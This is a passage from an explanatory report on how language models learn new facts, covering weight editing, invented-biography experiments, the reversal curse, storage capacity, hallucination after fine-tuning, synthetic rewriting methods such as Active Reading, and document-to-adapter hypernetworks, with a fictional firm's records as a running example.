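Editing has improved since that test. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the whole Wikidata stream through their editor, StableEdit, in groups of 100 facts. After 500,000 edits, the three models correctly answered 65–68% of the reworded questions and 71–75% of the edited ones, compared with 25–39% of the edited ones at the start. MEMIT's accuracy was close to zero after 17,000 edits. The gain comes mainly from rescaling each update by running averages over all the earlier ones, which keeps updates small and stops them interfering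 with one another. On one model an edit took about a tenth of a second, so 500,000 would take about 14 hours.

That makes editing usable, which it recently was not, though a quarter of the facts are still wrong. Ma and colleagues compare StableEdit only with other ways of changing weights, so it is unclear how it would compare with even the simple retrieval used in the Wikidata test. Two-hop questions also remain hard. After 20,000 edits, Mistral answered 37% of them correctly.

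Other researchers keep the new facts outside the weights. LightEdit, the method in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), leaves the model's parameters unchanged and uses a selector to find the edit that a question needs. This is retrieval from a store of corrections, so moving Wexcombe's renewal date to June 1 would mean changing one entry in the store.

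## What fictional biographies show about how facts enter the weights

In the news experiments, training on an article often left a model unable to answer questions about it, and adding paraphrases helped. Those experiments could not show why, because the models had already been trained on much of the public web, and a right answer might have come from the new article, older knowledge or a good guess. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu of Meta and Yuanzhi Li of Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI avoided this problem in part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) by controlling all of their models' training data. They invented 100,000 people and trained small models on their biographies, starting from random weights.

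Invented people are a better stand-in for private information than news in one way, because a model can't have learned anything about them beforehand. But their biographies are short, uniform and free of contradictions, and the models contain no other information about the world.

### A hundred thousand invented people

A program gave each fictional person a name and six facts. It drew the name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, and set the work city to the location of the employer's headquarters. It then wrote one sentence per fact, choosing each from about 50 templates. A typical biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and uses "she" in the sentences about the other five facts. The facts always appear in the same order, and the biographies average 73 tokens.

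Allen-Zhu and Li trained their main model, which had 124 million weights, on the biographies until it predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What major did Anya Briar Forger study?", and tested it on questions about the other half, counting only exact matches as correct. The model had therefore been trained on every test person's biography but not on any questions about that person.

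### Reciting a biography and answering questions about it

| What the model read about each person | Correct answers on the untouched half |
|---|---|
| One biography, sentences in the usual order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences in one random order | 4.4% |
| Five differently worded biographies, usual order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded biographies, each shuffled | 96.6% |
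| One biography, with question practice mixed into pretraining | 86.6% |

After reading a single version of each biography, the model could recite nearly all of them but answer almost no questions about them. It got a third of the answers right for birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the text, and averaged about 5% on the other five facts. A larger model with 682 million weights, nearly 7,000 for each person, still failed after 1,350 passes through the text. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the model answered almost perfectly about the people whose questions it had trained on, but learning the question format did not give it access to the other people's facts.

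Rewording and shuffling solved the problem, and so did mixing questions about half the people into pretraining, with questions making up 80% of the training entries. The model first learned the answers to those questions, then the biographies of the people they were about, and much later the biographies of everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to pupils who prepare for a test from past papers.

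Only some people need several biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each and kept one biography for each of the original people. Accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

This is encouraging for firms, because web pretraining data already includes varied descriptions of many people and companies. A pretrained model may therefore learn more from one copy of a document than the 9.7% suggests. But the 2023 news test shows that this isn't reliable, which is why some developers now rewrite whole document collections before training on them.

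### Where the model attaches a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal activations, to find out what the successful models had stored differently. They froze the trained network, apart from a small adjustment to the layer that takes in words, and trained probes at six points in each biography, one just before each fact. If a probe can predict the employer at the first point, when the model has processed little more than the name, the model has linked the employer to the name.

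In the model that had read one version, the probe identified the employer about 2% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, until the text reached the employer, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In the model that had read five shuffled versions, probes identified all six facts almost perfectly from the first point.

Next-word training explains the difference. The model learns to predict the employer from the text before it, which includes the birth date and birth city as well as the name. With 67,200 possible dates and 200 cities, there are about 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so fewer than one person in a hundred shares both with someone else. The date and city together therefore identify a person almost as well as the name does. Weights that predict the employer from the date and city reduce the loss just as effectively, but they are useless for a question that gives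 only the name. Shuffling removes this shortcut, because the employer sometimes comes first.

In a second test, the input was only a person's name. A probe's accuracy at reading the facts from the name closely tracked the model's later accuracy at answering questions. Fine-tuning on questions seems able to bring out a fact that pretraining has attached to the name, but it does little for a fact attached to something else.

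Suppose Wexcombe trains a model on its staff directory, which includes this entry: "Marta Quill joined Wexcombe Pumps on May 6, 2019. She works in purchasing. She manages the castings account. Her extension is 4417." After many passes over this one version, the model could complete the last sentence given the first three. It would probably give a wrong number if asked "What is Marta Quill's extension?", because the question contains neither the start date nor the castings account. It would be most likely to get her start date right, since that fact follows her name. If Wexcombe trained instead on five versions with different wording and sentence order, all beginning with her name, the model should answer questions about both her extension and her start date, but it still could not answer "Whose extension is 4417?"

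### Comparing, classifying and looking up in reverse

Even a fact that a model recalls perfectly may be hard for it to use. In part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) took a model that recalled people's birth dates and majors almost perfectly and trained it on simple operations with them. One task was to say whether a person was born in an even month. Although there are only twelve months to sort, the model was right 76% of the time after training on 10,000 people, against 50% for guessing. Another task was to say which of two people had the "luckier" major, according to an arbitrary ranking of 100 majors. Training on 50,000 people brought accuracy to 54%, and 2.5 million training examples helped very little.

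The model answered more accurately when it wrote down the relevant fact first. Writing "October" before answering raised its accuracy at judging whether a birth month was even to 94%, and writing down both majors raised its accuracy at comparing them to 99.6%. Training with this step did not help when the model had to answer immediately. Models could sometimes give a full birth date but not the year alone, because the training text had always put the month and day first.

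GPT-4 had the same weakness in 2023. It was right 52.3% of the time when asked to compare the birth dates of celebrities born between 1900 and 1910. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they should have much less trouble with a question such as whether Marta Quill joined before a colleague.

In the same experiments, the models scored close to zero on reverse lookup, where they had to name a person from the facts. They failed even when the question listed all six facts and asked only for the first name. Rewording and shuffling the biographies made no difference as long as the name came first. Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li put some facts before the name in the biographies.

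Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the same thing in large pretrained models and named it. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on invented facts, such as who composed a certain piece of music. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept the name and the description in the same order.

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
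|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For facts that had put the name first, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one, so better prompting is unlikely to produce the right name. Training on other facts in both orders didn't help either. But models could easily reverse a fact that was in the context. Retrieval avoids the reversal problem as long as the search finds the entry, and a search for "4417" in Wexcombe's directory would find Marta Quill's.

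The loss formula for continued pretraining suggests why training fails here. Minimizing each term makes a token more probable given the tokens before it. In Marta Quill's entry, her extension, 4417, comes after her name, so training makes the model more likely to produce the extension given her name, but no term trains it to produce her name given the extension. Editing methods such as ROME treat facts as entries in a lookup table. Her name is the key and 4417 is the value, so the reverse question needs a second entry with 4417 as the key.

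Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found evidence for this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, which compares training methods that also make a model fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. These methods improve reversal only if the training makes the model predict the name itself. Even then, probes suggested that the models stored the two directions as separate entries.

Other researchers change the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained on every text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, used a different recipe for the fine-tuning data and raised a one-billion-weight model's accuracy on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%.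 Allen-Zhu and Li had called the failure a fundamental limitation of models that read from left to right. The newer result makes that claim look too strong, although a directory with 50% accuracy would be of little use.

Wexcombe could add a sentence such as "Extension 4417 belongs to Marta Quill" to its training text, but someone would have to decide in advance which facts people will look up in reverse. A reasoning model might instead recall each employee's extension in turn until one matched, which might work for 40 employees but hardly for 100,000 customers.

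Some facts should not be reversed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always give a valid one. For example, Marta Quill works in purchasing, but "Who works in purchasing?" may have a dozen right answers.

### How much a model can hold

Lack of room doesn't explain these failures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of usable fact a model can store. Because a program drew the facts at random, the information in them is easy to count. One person's facts take

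log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

The factors are the numbers of possible pronouns, birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers. The work city adds nothing, because it follows from the employer. For a model with P weights that has read about N people, the capacity ratio is

R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and S₀ is the product inside the logarithm above. p₁ is the model's average loss on names and p₂ is its average loss on a person's facts, both measured with natural logarithms. A model that has learned all the facts has p₂ = 0 and gets the full 47.6 bits per person, while a model that guesses at random has p₂ = ln S₀ and gets none. Names also count toward the total because the model has to learn which of the possible names are in use.

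Models with 1 million to 500 million weights stored a peak of just over 2 bits per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. Reaching that peak required each fact to appear about 1,000 times in the training text. With 100 appearances, the peak was about 1 bit per weight. Storing the facts about 100,000 people, including their names, takes about 5.8 million bits, or about 3 million weights at 2 bits each. The model that scored 9.7% had 124 million weights, about forty times as many as it needed to store these facts.

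Training on 40 versions of each biography, written by Llama, barely reduced the number of facts the models stored per weight. Junk text reduced it much more. With seven tokens of junk for every useful one, and 100 appearances of each useful fact, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of 2. A firm that trains on its shared drive could try labeling its contracts and directory entries in the same way, to set them apart from old newsletters.

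Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, by measuring something different. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and counted how many bits shorter a string's ideal code became when the model was available to predict it. For a string x that takes H(x) bits to write down, the model θ has memorised

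H(x) + log₂ p(x | θ)

bits, where p(x | θ) is the probability it gives the string. Adding these up over larger and larger datasets gives a total that stops growing when the model is full. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

The 3.6 bits measure exact recall, whereas the 2 bits measure facts the model can also produce when asked a question. The figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates only about 0.8 bits per weight for small models that memorise random labels, and notes that such measurements show what models achieved, not an upper limit. All three studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

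Even at 0.8 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 5.6 billion bits. A directory of 400 employees at 50 bits each would need 20,000. An adapter has much less room, but still plenty for a directory. The harder part of training a firm's facts into a model is giving it enough varied repetitions of them.

### How new facts make old answers wrong

Adding new facts to a pretrained model can damage the many it already holds. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and questions about facts from Wikidata. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, sampled many answers, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it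 on other facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate check set peaked, after 5 to 10 passes, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did little harm. The damage came as it learned the rest. Across all the runs, a simple equation fitted test accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known share learned) − 8.3 × (unknown share learned)

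Both shares are fractions of the whole training set, and accuracy is in percentage points. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy was 37.5% with early stopping and 25.8% when training ran to the end. On facts that the model had always answered correctly before training, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Stopping early would not help Wexcombe, because the unknown facts are the ones it wants the model to learn.

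In a later study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found a way to teach models new facts with little damage to what they already knew. They trained newer open models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the models learned the unknown ones. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

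They then tried self-distillation. They briefly trained the model on known facts to teach it the question format, then saved a copy. During the rest of training, they penalised the model for next-token probabilities that differed from the copy's. The drop on old facts shrank to about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without self-distillation.

Training only some of the weights was less useful for adding facts. When Kaplan and colleagues changed only the attention layers, the model kept its old knowledge but learned just 1% of the new facts. The same restriction may have limited continued pretraining in the test on the 2024 events. But attention layers can hold facts. In part 3.3, Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward layers, and models trained from scratch still reached about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 appearances of each fact.

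To find the cause of the forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model to place invented locations in real countries. Some locations had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. After a million new facts, accuracy on known facts had fallen by 39 points with the name-like locations and by at most 4 with the identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a shortage of room alone can't explain the difference. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell more when the invented names looked more like real ones, by 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for two mixed kinds, and 10.3 for name-like strings.

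Their explanation uses the same keys and values as ROME. To a first approximation, one training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer y for an old subject by

η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, u_y and u_a are the output directions of the answer y and of the new fact's answer a, ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the k's are the keys of the two subjects. If "Bergadena" has a key close to Milan's, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. Learning a fact about a random identifier, whose key is further from Milan's, changes that answer much less. If this holds for company records, teaching a model thousands of employees' names would damage its existing knowledge more than teaching it part numbers.

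How the new facts are spread across the training set may also matter. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) again used invented biographies, but gave them to already pretrained models. They taught a model about some of the people through continued pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions. When every question of one kind, such as those about majors, concerned people new to the model, its accuracy on the majors of people it had already learned about fell by more than half. Accuracy on other kinds of questions also fell, but by less.

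Keeping some known facts of the same kind in the training set reduced the damage. Without them, even a few new facts did serious harm. The models attended less to the person's name in the question, and the damage spread most to questions with similar wording. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of that attention and undid much of the damage.

Fine-tuning only on questions about Wexcombe's directory would be close to the worst case, because every extension number would be new to the model. Wexcombe could reduce the risk by mixing in facts of a similar kind that the model already holds, particularly towards the end of fine-tuning.

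## Teaching a model company filings by rewriting them

The invented biographies showed that a model usually has to see a fact in several wordings and orders before it can answer questions about it. Wexcombe has only one wording of its castings contract. Staff could restate it fifty times, but a language model can do this far more cheaply. Since 2024, several research groups have used models to expand small document collections into training sets hundreds of times larger. One such method, Active Reading, was tried on public companies' financial filings.

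### A library of 265 articles

Active Reading follows an earlier method, EntiGraph, which Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) presented in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*. They wanted to teach Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the contents of 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. The collection came to 1.3 million tokens, while earlier projects that adapted models to fields such as medicine or law had used at least ten thousand times as much text.

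EntiGraph first has a strong model, GPT-4, list the people, places, things and concepts in a document. GPT-4 then gets the document again, along with two or three items from the list, and writes a passage about how those items are connected. A document with 30 items has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible triples, so GPT-4 can write many different passages about it. One passage on Wexcombe's contract might connect the supplier with the renewal date, and another might connect the renewal date with the notice period.

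GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens this way, about 350 for every original token. Yang, Band and colleagues trained the model on this text, mixed with some general web text, and tested it on 4,609 questions with four options each. Its accuracy without access to the articles rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original articles instead of the generated text lowered its accuracy. Adding plain paraphrases raised accuracy so slowly that the researchers stopped generating them at 38 million tokens.

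With retrieval, the untrained model scored 60.4%, so training alone had achieved about 80% of the gain that retrieval gave. The trained model with retrieval scored 62.6%. The search found the right article for 99.6% of questions, so nearly all the remaining errors came from how the model read the text. GPT-4, given the whole article, scored 86.1%. Its lead of 23.5 points over the trained model with retrieval was more than ten times the 2.2 points that training added to retrieval.

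It may seem odd that rewriting helps, since it adds no information to the documents. Yang, Band and colleagues explain it with a simple model in which the documents state some links between items, and a language model learns only the links that it has seen in writing. If the contract links the castings to the supplier, and another page links the supplier to a phone number, no text links the castings to the phone number. EntiGraph picks pairs at random and writes out the connection whenever a chain of stated links exists. After t passages, the share of links that the model knows is roughly

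Acc(t) ≈ p + C × (1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of links stated outright, and C depends on how many pairs a chain connects. The size of the kth group of pairs is μ(k), and aₖ is the chance that one new passage covers a given pair in that group. With a thousand items and an average of two stated links from each, the documents state 0.2% of all possible links, but chains connect about 63% of pairs. The curve rises quickly at first, then in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, and then levels off at a limit set by the documents. It fits the measured accuracy well, although real models infer some things they have not read.

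The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), reports two further checks. When the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B wrote the passages, accuracy was lower but grew at the same rate, so the gain did not depend on GPT-4 passing on its own knowledge. A hand check of 150 generated sentences found that about half were interpretation and that the source supported 94% of the rest. For a contract, one unsupported factual sentence in 18 would be a serious problem, and Yang warns that harder documents could produce more.

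### Letting the model choose how to study

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, argue that the best way to study a document depends on the document. They show a model the text and ask for strategies tailored to it for learning and remembering everything it contains. They then prompt the model with the document and one strategy at a time, and the model writes what the strategy calls for. For a Wikipedia page about an engineering award, the strategies they show are a timeline of the winners, a song using their names, and associations with familiar things, which linked the 2009 winner, John Hopfield, to the Hopfield network. For Wexcombe's contract, a model might write a calendar of deadlines or a quiz for a new buyer.

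In a second version, the prompt names the kind of test to come, such as a trivia competition. The model first writes likely questions, then a strategy for memorising each kind of information.

Lin and colleagues generated about 4 billion words for each method they compared. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on these for 20,000 steps, mixing in 10% general web text to protect its other abilities, though this was not strictly necessary at this scale. Passages written by a model with 70 billion weights gave slightly worse results than those written by an 8B model, 62% against 66% on the Wikipedia questions.

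Those 3,449 questions ask for obscure facts that appear in Wikipedia. The other test, FinanceBench, has 10,231 questions about the financial disclosures of listed companies. Some ask for a figure or fact from a filing, and others need calculation or logical reasoning. GPT-4o graded the answers.

| Llama 3.1 8B, share of correct answers | Wikipedia questions | Filings, finding a fact | Filings, all questions |
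|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7% | 4% | 6% |
| Trained on the documents, repeated | 16% | 18% | 10% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 26% | 44% | 18% |
| Trained on generated questions and answers | 48% | 44% | 17% |
| Active Reading, general prompt | 63% | 66% | 27% |
| Active Reading, prompt naming the test | 66% | 61% | 25% |
| Untrained, with gold context | 66% | 85% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with gold context | 91% | 92% | 57% |

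Lin and colleagues think Active Reading did best because its passages repeated one another less. Missing answers don't explain the differences between the training methods. In a sample of 100 Wikipedia questions, the text generated by every method contained most of the answers, and the generated questions covered more of them than any other method's text.

The model may not need to invent its own strategies. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced them with seven fixed prompts, including ones for a mind map, a case study and a teacher's explanation. With the same amount of generated text, the fixed prompts matched or beat Active Reading on three tests, including the QuALITY questions.

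### What the gold-context scores mean

On the Wikipedia questions, Active Reading did as well as gold context, where the model is given the correct article. This is a good result, but the model given the article was an 8B model that still got a third of the questions wrong. A 70B model given the article got 91% right. A firm that uses retrieval can choose a stronger model to read the documents, so 91% is the fairer target.

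On the filings, the trained model scored lower than even the weak reader, by 19 points on finding facts and 18 points overall. Most of the overall gap comes from the questions that need reasoning, based on a rough calculation from the table. After training on generated questions, the model found 44.2% of the facts but answered only 17.2% of all questions correctly. Even if it got every other question wrong, fact-finding questions could make up at most 39% of the test. They therefore account for at most 7 points of the overall gap, and the other questions for at least 10.

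Lin and colleagues conclude that a model still reasons better over a document in its context than over facts in its weights. One cause may be that the model has to recall every fact it needs correctly. For example, working out how a company's profit margin changed between two years takes four numbers, the revenue and the profit for each year. If the model recalls each number correctly 66% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right 19% of the time. If it recalls each correctly 85% of the time, it gets all four right 52% of the time. Writing down each number before calculating would help, as it did with the invented biographies, but a wrong number would still give a wrong margin.

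### Why recall falls as the collection grows

The articles behind the Wikipedia questions make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues expanded the training set with rewritten versions of other articles, to cover 4 and then 16 times as many documents, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. Even the larger set covered less than 2% of Wikipedia.

Each document presumably got a smaller share of the training, which would explain some of the drop. Lin and colleagues also suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They had used 0.00001, a typical value for fine-tuning, and thought such small steps kept the model from storing so many new facts. They raised the rate thirtyfold, to 0.0003, which is closer to what developers use in pretraining.

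The higher rate damaged abilities the model already had, so they also added more general text. They kept the training on the original articles at 5,000 steps while adding increasing amounts of other material, half of it rewritten Wikipedia and half general pretraining text. The articles' share of the mix fell from 80% to 2.5%. At 80%, the model did badly on both the target questions and a general test. Both scores recovered as the other material grew, and accuracy on the target questions returned to its earlier level without any more steps on those articles.

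Partway through this recovery, the models made plausible mistakes. Asked who won the engineering award in 2010, one named Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in another year. A model trained on Wexcombe's files might similarly give a buyer the renewal date of the wrong contract, and the buyer would be less likely to notice that mistake than nonsense. Lin and colleagues don't know why general text helps. It may restore an ability that the model needs for recall, or it may keep the weights easier to change.

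Restoring recall this way takes a lot of computation. The run with the 2.5% mix processed 839 billion tokens, 40 times as many as plain fine-tuning on the original articles. Lin and colleagues built their largest model, WikiExpert, by rewriting all 6 million Wikipedia articles into 1 trillion tokens, adding 1 trillion tokens of general text and training on everything four times. On SimpleQA, the larger test from which the Wikipedia questions came, WikiExpert scored 23.5%, against 7.3% for Llama 8B and 17.1% for a Llama model about fifty times its size, but this was far below the 66% that the small collection allowed. WikiExpert's scores also fell from 54% to 49% on a mathematics test and from 48% to 39% on a programming test, though most other scores moved by less than 1.5 points.

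Adapters show the same decline with only dozens of documents. Figuerola Hurtado (2026), in *Data Quality over Capacity*, trained adapters for a small Gemma model on questions and answers generated from the paper's documents. An adapter of rank 64 recalled 71% of the tested facts from 25 documents but only 50% from 50 documents. Doubling the rank raised recall on the 50 documents to 64%. With 99 documents, rank 256 did worse than rank 128 until he halved the learning rate, which raised recall at rank 256 from 47% to 62%. Lin and colleagues instead needed a higher learning rate, so the best rate depends on the set-up.

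He attributes the decline to a shortage of capacity, but the adapter is very unlikely to have been literally full. A rank-64 adapter in his set-up has 103 million weights, so even at one bit per weight it could hold about 13 megabytes of facts, far more than 50 ordinary documents are likely to contain. As with the biographies, the difficulty seems to be getting facts into the weights in a usable form.

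### What the generated text costs

Lin and colleagues generated 4 billion words to teach a model roughly 6,000 Wikipedia articles, which is well over half a million words per article. Other methods need less text, though still a lot. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimated from fitted curves how much text Qwen3 models would need to match retrieval on the QuALITY questions. A model with 14 billion weights would need 102 times as many tokens as the original articles contain, an 8B model 142 times and a 1.7B model 813 times.

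They also estimate the computing power. If a model with M weights writes D tokens and a model with N weights trains on them, the number of arithmetic operations is about

2MD + 6ND

For a 70B writer, an 8B learner and 700 million tokens, this comes to 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 18.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. This estimate assumes the chip runs at its theoretical peak and counts one pass over the text, while Han and colleagues trained for two passes. The true figure is probably several times higher, but still small for a collection of 265 articles.

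The compute needed grows in proportion to the size of the collection. If Wexcombe's shared drive held 100 million tokens and needed the same 400-fold expansion, the estimate would be about 1,060 chip-hours, again assuming the chips run at peak speed. Most of that time would go into rewriting newsletters and old drafts unless someone sorted the files first. When the renewal date changes, Wexcombe has to replace every generated passage that mentions the old date before it trains again.

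Some of the expense may be avoidable. *DKL* (2026) describes a method of the same name that trains a base model on new documents, then combines the resulting weight change with the change that turned the base model into a chat model. The method outperformed several earlier ones with much less generated text, and it avoids repeating the costly instruction training that usually follows.

### Training and retrieval together

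Lin and colleagues did not test a retrieval system, but they concede that good ones do nearly as well on their tests as a model given the gold context, so retrieval keeps a substantial lead over training. But they point out that retrieval systems are slower and more complex, and that a model may relate facts better if they are all in its weights.

Han and colleagues compared training with retrieval directly. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million tokens from each of four existing methods, including EntiGraph and Active Reading. With every method, accuracy on the QuALITY questions levelled off below retrieval. They then mixed generated questions with Active Reading passages in equal parts, and accuracy kept rising until it passed retrieval. They reason that the passages supply the facts and the questions mostly teach the model how to recall them. In support of this, training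 on generated questions about medical records improved the model's scores on QuALITY's stories.

They improved the passages further by telling the model to focus each one on a particular question. Accuracy fell when the training text lacked labels such as the company's name and the document's title. Wexcombe's contract would need such a label because it may refer only to "the Supplier".

| Han and colleagues, accuracy | Retrieval only | Training only | Both |
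|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Llama 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY, Qwen 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Medical records, Llama 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Medical records, Qwen 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Company filings, Llama 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Company filings, Qwen 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Combining training with retrieval did best in all six comparisons. In the 2023 news test, by contrast, training on the documents made models worse at using retrieved passages. The difference may come from the much greater amount and variety of generated text, or from the general text that Han and colleagues mixed in.

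The results for filings are the least certain. They rest on 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference between 52.6% and 48.0% could easily be due to chance. The comparison also somewhat favours training, because the retrieval baseline used a model without the question practice, as in the test on the 2024 events.

### How close filings are to private files

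Company filings resemble a firm's own records more than news or invented biographies do. They are long, formal and full of figures, and the same items recur every year with different values. But companies write them for outsiders, so a filing gives the company's full name, follows a standard format and seldom contradicts itself.

Filings are also public, and Llama 3.1 may have read some of them in pretraining, as well as news reports that quote their figures. But it scored only 4% on finding facts before further training, so it could recall very little and the filings were nearly new to it. The Wikipedia questions are a weaker stand-in for private information. Lin and colleagues say that every mainstream model has seen those facts several times, so Active Reading may partly have made existing knowledge easier to recall. QuALITY has a similar problem, since Llama 3 8B answered 39.5% of its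 questions correctly before further training, against 25% for guessing.

The untrained model had essentially no information about the documents used in the adapter experiment. On 15 of them, Figuerola Hurtado's adapter recalled 84% of the tested facts, against 59% for a simple keyword-based retrieval system and 66% for the untrained model with the right passage in its context. However, he ran each experiment once, and his scoring rule favours short answers in the style the adapter had learned. The test questions were also reworded versions of training questions about the same facts. The same weakness made supervised fine-tuning look so good on the events of 2024.

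His largest improvement, from 58% to 86% of all test questions, came from shortening the answers and dropping trivia from the generated questions. Shorter answers would suit a firm, but a language model that drops trivia might also drop details the firm needs, such as a renewal date of March 19.

Researchers have begun to build better stand-ins for private documents. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2026) contains web-style documents about invented events, which no model can have seen in pretraining, though Kirchenbauer and colleagues report that realistic fiction is hard to produce. Butler (2026) notes that no widely used dataset yet realistically reflects a company's internal knowledge. His *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* provides about 500,000 generated chats, emails, tickets and shared files, some of them misfiled, nearly duplicated or contradictory. Active Reading has also spread to other specialist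 fields, and *EVE* (2026) used it to write training text for an Earth observation model. Testing Active Reading on files as untidy as Butler's would show whether a model learns the date in a signed contract or a conflicting date in an abandoned draft.

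## Turning a document into a small weight update, and what that saves

Active Reading and similar methods can put a document collection into a model's weights, but only after one model has written hundreds of times as much text and another has trained on it. In 2026 several research groups tried to avoid a training run for each document. They trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to read a document once and produce an adapter for it. With such a system, Wexcombe could turn its castings contract into weights in about a second, then ask the model about the renewal date without putting the contract in the context.

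### How an adapter changes a layer

As in the news experiments, an adapter adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a fixed weight matrix W. If aᵢ is the ith row of A and bᵢ the ith column of B, the output for an activation x changes, apart from a scaling constant, by

BAx = b₁(a₁ · x) + b₂(a₂ · x) + … + b_r(a_r · x)

The adapter takes the dot product of the activation x with each row of A, then adds the matching column of B to the output in proportion to the result. Each row and column pair works like a key and value in ROME, which edits a matrix by adding a single pair. An adapter of rank 16 adds 16 pairs to each matrix, and a fact may be spread across several of them.

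Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, generate adapters for Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers. The feed-forward part of each layer has three matrices that convert between vectors of 2,560 and 9,728 numbers. A full matrix therefore has about 24.9 million weights, while a rank-16 update to it has

16 × (2,560 + 9,728) = 196,608

which is less than 1% as many. Three matrices in each of 36 layers bring the adapter to 21.2 million weights, or 40.5 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a million bytes). A server can keep one copy of the model in memory and switch adapters between questions, which took Zhong and colleagues about a millisecond.

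### Learning to imitate a model that has the document

*Doc-to-LoRA*, from Sakana AI, builds on context distillation. In this method, one copy of a model receives a document and a question and writes an answer. A second copy receives only the question, and training adjusts its weights until its next-token probabilities match the first copy's. Nobody has to write example answers by hand, but the second copy can at best become as good as the first.

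Ordinary context distillation needs a new training run for every document. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, instead trained a hypernetwork H to produce the weight change directly from the document. Its training minimises, over many documents and questions,

J(x, y, c) = KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ+H(c)(y | x) )

Here θ is the model's fixed weights, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. Training used about 3.2 million texts, mostly educational web pages, with generated questions, and took five days on eight Nvidia H200 chips.

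To make an adapter, the system runs the frozen model over the document and records the activations of every token at every layer. The hypernetwork has a fixed set of learned queries that attend to these activations, and each query yields one row of A and one column of B. A long document goes through in chunks of up to 8,000 tokens, each of which gets its own adapter of rank 8. Stacking the K adapters into one larger adapter is the same as adding their updates:

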